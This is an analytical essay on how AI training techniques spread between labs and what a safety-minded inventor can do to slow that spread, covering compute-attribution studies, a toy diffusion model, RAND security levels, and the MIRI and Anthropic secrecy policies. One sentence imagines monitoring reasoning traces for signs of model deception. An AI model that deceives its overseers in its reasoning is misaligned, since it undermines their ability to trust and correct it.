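If labs differ mainly in computing power, a competitor's lag tells us little about who has which technique. The most thorough attempt to separate the two comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected training compute and test scores for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The test, MMLU-Pro, has multiple-choice questions on many subjects. They then fitted this equation:

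ln(score / (1 − score)) = a + b × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The left side, called the log-odds, is 0 for a score of 50% and 1.7 for a score of about 85%. The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the developer term captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better than expected from their compute. The remainder is specific to each model.

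The estimate for b was 0.79, so ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. Any other advantage can then be converted into a multiple of compute. At the same compute, models from the last of the three periods had log-odds 0.69 higher than those from the first, which is equivalent to having about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)).

Compute explained about a third of the differences in performance among all the models, and the developer explained 14%. Nearly half remained unexplained. The figure that bears most on frontier labs comes from applying the equation to the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's to compute, and summarize this as 80 to 90%. They break down the improvement between the two models as follows:

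| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| About 5,000 times as much compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Difference between OpenAI and Meta | +0.3 |
| Factors specific to the two models | −1.3 |
| Total (a rise in score from 30.2% to 84.6%) | +2.5 |

The parts don't sum exactly to the total because of rounding. On these figures, compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement, and a lab with excellent methods but few chips would fall behind.

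The 80 to 90% figure deserves less confidence than a sample of 809 models suggests, because it describes only two of them. GPT-4.5's compute is an outsider's estimate. The result also depends on using the same b for every model. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the 61 largest models from major developers, b fell to 0.47. With that value, a 5,000-fold increase in compute accounts for 1.7 of the 2.5 points, or about two-thirds, and shared progress would be equivalent to about a 50-fold increase in compute instead of a 7.5-fold one. Sixty-one models are too few to be conclusive, but they resemble frontier models more than the rest of the sample does.

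The study also excludes reasoning models such as o1, because the data don't include the compute they use while answering. This leaves out reinforcement learning on reasoning traces, one of the most valuable secrets of the period. When the ten excluded models were added, progress at the frontier appeared less dependent on compute, although compute remained the largest factor.

The equation also can't isolate the benefit of a technique that makes a large training run possible. Moonshot needed QK-Clip to keep attention scores under control when it trained Kimi K2, but most of the benefit of such a method would count as compute in a regression like this one.

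The developer estimates are least certain for the companies of most interest. OpenAI's models appear to use compute about ten times as efficiently as those of small developers, but the standard error is so large that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from one fifth to several hundred. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are similarly imprecise, so we can't tell from the study whether these three companies have better techniques than anyone else.

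Among smaller models, the evidence for a secret sauce is stronger. NVIDIA and Microsoft have the highest estimates, both about 60 times the efficiency of small developers, compared with 2.3 times for DeepSeek. Some of Microsoft's apparent advantage may come from other models, since it trained its small Phi models partly on text generated by larger ones. Mertens and colleagues count the use of a teacher model as part of a company's secret sauce, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

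The same problem affects their example of how far the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 16.6% with 10^23.1 operations, and NVIDIA's Minitron 4B later scored 18.0% with 10^21.4, about a fiftieth as many. NVIDIA made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion weights and distilling the original into the smaller model. The figure of 10^21.4 seems to cover only that last step.

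Models from the same company also differed widely. After allowing for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. With equal compute, that gap is comparable to one model scoring 30% and the other 60%. On a mathematics test, the efficiency gap was 186-fold.

A company presumably knows its own techniques, so secrecy can't explain most of the spread among its models. Some of the spread must come from specialization, since a model built for programming may do badly on general knowledge. Errors in the compute figures may explain some, and luck or failed experiments probably explain some too. If one company's models can differ this much, a single strong model from a competitor is poor evidence that the competitor has a new technique.

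### Capability lags and technique lags

All the lags measured between AI models are capability lags, the time until another lab's model performs equally well. The technique lag, the time until another lab can use the same method, may be much shorter. OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture and settings in May 2020, so anyone could read about most of the technique immediately, but an equally good open model didn't appear for another 23 months.

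A shortage of chips can by itself produce a lag between labs. Suppose two labs use identical methods, one has a tenth of the other's compute, and both quadruple their compute every year. The smaller lab will reach each level of performance about 1.7 years (log 10 / log 4) after the larger one.

The lag in capability between two labs can also be shorter than the lag in their methods. A lab with three times the compute can match the test scores of a competitor whose methods need only a third as much. Distillation has a similar effect. Buck and Anders warn that the gap in capability between open and closed models therefore understates how far behind the open developers' algorithms are.

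Release dates can also hide part of a lead. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after it finished pretraining the model. If a competitor had matched GPT-4 three months after that release and published immediately, it would have seemed three months behind, when the real lag was closer to ten.

None of these figures can be attributed to a single channel. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that his new colleagues had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 gave the work an organizational push. DeepMind's seven-month lag with Gopher could therefore reflect its own research, OpenAI's papers and knowledge brought by people who changed employers. The shared progress in the secret-sauce study cannot be attributed to one channel either, because the estimate would be the same whether every lab had read about a technique in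 one paper or each had discovered it independently.

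## Which channels a safety-minded inventor can close

A lab that wants to slow the spread of a technique for safety reasons can close some channels by itself, and others only by giving up money, recruits or research speed. It can't stop another lab's own research or take back hints that are already public.

| Who can close it | Channel | Means | Main cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inventor alone | Papers and preprints | Publish late or not at all | Recruits who want to publish; outside checking | Everything already published |
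| The inventor alone | Code | Keep it private | Free improvements from outsiders | Reimplementation from any description |
| The inventor alone | Weights | Keep them on the lab's own servers | Outside research on the model | Theft |
| The inventor, at a price | Inference from the product | Delay the product or keep it internal | Revenue and users | Rumours |
| The inventor, at a price | Distillation | Hide reasoning traces and other API detail, check accounts | Honest customers lose data or get blocked | Ordinary answers |
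| The inventor, at a price | Job moves | Tell fewer people; use non-competes where they are legal | Slower research, higher pay | What leavers remember |
| The inventor, at a price | Talk, suppliers, leaks and theft | Divide up knowledge, vet and monitor people | Slower research, less freedom for staff | Accidents and determined states |
| Nobody | Independent rediscovery | None | None | Other labs' research |
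| Nobody | Hints already public | None | None | Rivals know what to look for |

Closing the first three channels can make hiring harder, as Cottier suggested. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), adds that the most capable young researchers gain the most from showing their skill in papers, so a secretive lab may lose the people it most wants to hire.

### A simple model of the delay

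A small calculation shows how the channels combine. Suppose each channel has a fixed chance per month of delivering the technique to the first rival, and that the channels work independently. The monthly rates then add up, and the average wait is

mean wait = 1 / (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)

Nobody has measured these rates, so the ones here are invented: 0.03 for job moves, 0.03 for talk and leaks, 0.10 for inference from the product, and 0.04 for rediscovery. Publishing the technique adds 1.0.

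| Policy | Total rate per month | Mean wait in months |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the technique and sell the product | 1.20 | 0.8 |
| Sell the product but don't publish | 0.20 | 5 |
| The same, and halve job moves and talk | 0.17 | 5.9 |
| Neither publish nor sell | 0.10 | 10 |
| The same, and halve job moves and talk | 0.07 | 14.3 |
| The same, and stop job moves and talk completely | 0.04 | 25 |

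Strict staff rules gain the lab less than a month while the product is on sale, but more than four months if the lab has already withheld the product. A lab should therefore deal with its fastest channel first, because money spent on the others before then may be wasted.

Chance can make the actual wait much shorter or longer than the average. At a total rate of 0.20, the rival has a 45% chance of getting the technique within three months and a 9% chance of still not having it after a year.

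The model leaves out the time a rival needs to build something with the technique after learning it. If that takes four months, the rival is ready after 4.8 months if the inventor publishes, and after 9 months if the inventor sells the product without publishing. Secrecy makes the time a rival takes to learn the technique about six times as long, but it less than doubles the total time.

Real channels also affect one another. A product launch shows rivals whom to hire and what to ask about, and gives their own researchers a reason to search. Withholding the product would probably slow the other channels too, making the wait longer than 10 months. The history of o1 is consistent with this, since competitors responded much faster to its launch than to the earlier rumours.

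A secret technique is probably safest when it is new. More employees learn it as the lab puts it to use, and rediscovering it gets easier as public research advances.

Finally, the model only covers the technique's spread to the first rival. For safety, it may matter more when the most careless lab gets the technique, and that lab could be the second or the tenth to receive it.

### RAND's five security levels

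How often a technique spreads through job moves and talk depends on how many people know it. If a lab cuts that number from 20 to 5, and each person is as likely to leave or talk as before, both rates fall by three-quarters. RAND calls splitting up knowledge like this compartmentalization, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make it the main principle of their plan for protecting techniques. The plan has five levels. Each level includes everything in the levels below and is designed to stop a stronger class of attacker.

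| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Ordinary security, such as multi-factor login and encrypted disks |
| 2 | A professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Sensitive work goes only to teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Codenamed compartments, monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices for research |
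| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and the help of a state | Networks cut off from the outside, two-person access, limits on travel |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years, $1 billion and the help of a leading state | One compartment per person, no remote work, government-style vetting |

RAND illustrates the levels with an imaginary lab that has found a recipe for training models with much less computing power. Dr. Chen, who chooses training data on another team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr. Chen downloads it to her laptop.

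At level 2 her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary without the recipe. At level 3 someone cleared for the recipe writes a version that leaves out the techniques, and a monitoring system records the transfer and raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged anything before. At level 4 two people must approve the request, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if the copy leaked.

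By level 5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who are not cleared for the technical content. Two researchers prepare the summary in a shielded building, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on removable media.

The example makes the upper levels look better than they are, because Dr. Chen knows exactly what to ask. Researchers also get ideas from details they come across by chance, which she would never see. She also couldn't easily ask a follow-up question.

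Level 4 also covers employees' private lives. They have to report certain relationships, submit publications for review and follow social media rules. They may work remotely only from approved fixed locations, and guards can search their bags when they leave the lab. They must take holidays, so that whoever fills in might notice anything odd. The lab also bans AI coding assistants that run on someone else's computers.

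At level 5, staff may have to live on or next to the site. The lab also limits the most sensitive techniques to people with one country's security clearance and doesn't routinely share them with foreign nationals. These restrictions would probably exclude many of its current researchers. Secure buildings and vetting can take years to arrange and may require government help.

The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed on levels 1 and 2 and on the need for compartments, but disagreed about whether the upper levels are worth their cost. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive. Most of the people with an intelligence background considered measures such as soundproofing and shielded buildings essential against hostile states, but some cybersecurity specialists doubted this.

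Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the levels a preliminary framework, and no frontier lab has publicly tested the upper ones. Even if level 5 worked perfectly, it would only stop people from taking or passing on the technique. At the invented rates above, a lab that stopped all job moves and talk but kept selling a product that reveals the technique would raise the average wait from 5 months to about 7. Level 5 makes much more sense for a technique that the product doesn't reveal, such as a cheaper way to train the same model.

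### MIRI's nondisclosure policy

In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, stopped publishing most of its research. Its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay internal unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular benefit to safety.

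MIRI was trying to clarify basic concepts, such as what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal, and could not tell whether the answers would also help people build more powerful systems. It compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors by calculating an upper and a lower bound for every number. This makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI would have been happy to publish an idea like that widely. Researchers relied on probability theory to develop methods that can recognise a cat in a photograph, though the theory can't do this by itself. MIRI feared that its own ideas might turn out to be more like probability theory, and that it could take years to find out.

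Some of MIRI's other reasons for not publishing had little to do with dangerous information. Writing papers took time, and few AI researchers had a use for MIRI's early results. MIRI had also found that its researchers thought more freely in closed retreats, where they didn't have to judge whether an idea was safe to share while they were still developing it.

MIRI expected substantial drawbacks. It would get less outside feedback, collaborate less with researchers who shared its concerns, and find it harder to attract donors and recognise good recruits. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called the policy the most extreme reaction to dangerous research it had seen.

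Hiring did not suffer at first. In its review of 2018, MIRI reported adding three research staff since its last fundraiser and expected six to eight hires by the end of 2019. But by 2024 it was turning to policy and public outreach. In a comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, a reader who welcomed the change agreed that researchers were very unlikely to solve the technical problem in time.

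Outsiders can't judge whether MIRI's secrecy prevented any harm, because they don't know what it withheld. Secrecy was also unusually easy for MIRI. It had a small staff, no product to sell, and a research programme that it described as very different from mainstream machine learning, so few people were likely to rediscover its results. A frontier lab would have far more channels to close and would lose more by closing them.

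### Anthropic's early restraint

Anthropic, which did have a product, tried a less strict approach. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explained that the company generally didn't publish research that makes AI systems more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It did publish research on making models safer and checking whether they are safe.

Anthropic also delayed releasing its product. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. By March 2023 Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had become smaller.

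By holding Claude back, Anthropic may well have delayed the public demonstration of what such a model could do, but only until competitors nearly caught up less than a year later. By then it was giving up customers for little further delay. Anthropic also believed that useful safety research required frontier models. These are expensive, so a lab with that belief will find it hard to stay out of the market for long.

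Some people expected Anthropic to keep holding back its best models. In the forum discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a reader recalled an employee saying that the company wanted its capabilities to be near the front but not at it, to avoid speeding up the race. The post *What could be more topical on the EAF* claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. The company later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that, according to the post, it described as advancing the frontier.

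People who talked to Anthropic's staff at the time disagree about whether this was ever its policy. In the 2023 statement, the company said only that it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It has since become less reluctant to demonstrate them, as its early publication of Mythos's test results shows.

Keeping research private was a much easier policy to maintain. It cost Anthropic no sales, and it would have made commercial sense even for a company that didn't care about safety.

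### Arguments about openness

Bostrom's main argument against openness is that it could make a race between AI developers closer. Suppose a leading lab is six months ahead and needs four months to make its system safe. It can take the four months and still finish first. If open publication has cut its lead to two months, it has to choose between safety and winning. Bostrom worries most about openness in code and science when developers are close to very advanced AI.

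Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* makes a related argument with two imaginary scientists. Dr. Good discovers the principles of superintelligent AI and puts them on the internet, but waits to build it until she has done the safety work. Dr. Amoral downloads her findings and switches the system on. If everyone has the plans, the most careless person determines how soon the system is built. The story assumes that Dr. Amoral has a big enough computer. Few companies can afford frontier training, which gives some protection, at least for techniques that only help with very large models.

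Secrecy is also dangerous, because one group could end up with all the power. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) considered this fear justified. Bostrom agrees that openness may make a small group less likely to monopolize the benefits of AI, but he finds the other political effects of openness more problematic.

Delaying a technique also delays its benefits. Bostrom gives the example of self-driving cars, which could eventually reduce the roughly 1.2 million road deaths each year. He concludes that faster progress is probably good in the short and medium term, and that a single lab plausibly speeds it up by publishing more of its basic research. He has doubts about the long term. An inventor who shares them should be much more willing to withhold a technique that brings superintelligence closer than one that makes today's chatbots cheaper to run.

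In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked more narrowly whether publishing research does more to help people misuse it or to help others prevent misuse. They found that AI researchers had borrowed many of their arguments from computer security, where experts often favour disclosure. For example, when OpenAI held back GPT-2, one of the Brown University students who recreated it objected that people who find a software flaw often wait only about a month before publishing it.

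Software flaws are unusually easy to repair. A company can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and millions of computers install it automatically. Some technologies are more like locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and fixing that flaw requires landlords to physically replace their locks. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably improves security less in AI than in computer security.

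Someone capable enough to discover a technique anyway gains little from its publication, and someone who couldn't use it gains nothing, so those in between gain most. For AI labs, this suggests that publication helps a strong second-tier company more than it helps the inventor's closest competitor or a small group without chips. An inventor who worries mainly about its closest competitor therefore has less reason to keep quiet than one who worries about the next twenty labs.

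Researchers often defend publication by arguing that somebody else would soon publish the same work. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because if every lab reasons that way, they all publish. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice for labs that can agree on a rule, but an inventor who expects others to publish within weeks will achieve very little by following it alone, except perhaps to set an example.

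Their analysis covers only deliberate misuse, and they stress that the wider benefits of openness could outweigh the harm. One benefit is that outsiders find mistakes. Besiroglu and colleagues could correct one of DeepMind's scaling estimates only because DeepMind had published it. Strict compartments also remove some scrutiny by a lab's own staff, because a safety researcher who isn't cleared for a training method can't warn anyone about its side effects.

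### Safety results that reveal the technique

Bostrom thinks openness about safety measures is plausibly good in both the short and long term, and most people in this debate would probably agree. But a safety result can be hard to separate from the technique a lab wants to withhold.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known example. It helps developers make models more honest and less harmful, but it also made models much easier to sell. Anthropic acknowledges that people in AI safety often debate whether it was safety research, and argues that it was, because later safety methods built on it. One of these is Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers by a set of written principles. This method is useful to any developer, including careless ones, because it reduces the need for human feedback.

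A safety paper can also reveal a technique just by mentioning it. If OpenAI had published a paper in early 2024 on how to monitor long reasoning traces for signs of deception, competitors would have learned that OpenAI was training models to produce such traces. That might have given them a good part of what they later learned from the o1 announcement.

A lab can publish its safety tests and their results without disclosing the training method, as OpenAI did in its system cards for GPT-4 and o1. Readers then learn what can go wrong, but they can't tell whether a problem came from the hidden method or whether a remedy that worked on the lab's model would work on their own.

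### Delayed, partial and selective disclosure

An inventor doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The simplest compromise is to wait, as DeepMind reportedly does with some papers for six months. How much that gains depends on the other channels. With the invented rates above and the product on sale, the chance that a rival already has the technique when the six months are up is

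1 − e^(−0.20 × 6) ≈ 70%

With the embargo, the average wait is 3.7 months, compared with 0.8 if the lab publishes immediately and 5 if it never publishes. The lab gets about 70% of the benefit of permanent secrecy and can still give its researchers credit for their work. If it has also withheld the product and halved job moves and talk, the average wait is only 5.5 months with the same embargo, compared with 14.3 if it never publishes. A long silence is therefore worth its drawbacks mainly for a lab that has also closed its other channels.

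MIRI noted that the later it released a safety result, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely they were to waste effort finding it themselves.

Partial disclosure means choosing what to release. Shevlane and Dafoe list the options, roughly from least to most helpful to an unskilled user: basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained models and easy-to-use tools. A lab could release tools for defence and withhold the rest. But they warn that when a publication omits the code, other people often write their own, which is how many reinforcement learning methods got into shared frameworks. Leaving out the code therefore keeps a technique from unskilled users for a while but hardly slows a frontier lab.

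Selective disclosure means telling only certain people. MIRI kept open the option of sharing results with other closed safety groups, and Bostrom favours letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. This restores some of the scrutiny that secrecy removes, but everyone who learns the technique can pass it on. If sharing doubled the rates at which the technique spreads through job moves and talk, the average time before it leaves a lab with no product on sale would fall from 10 months to about 6. The lab can reduce this loss of time by giving outside reviewers access to the model and the test results, and explaining the training method only to the few who need it.
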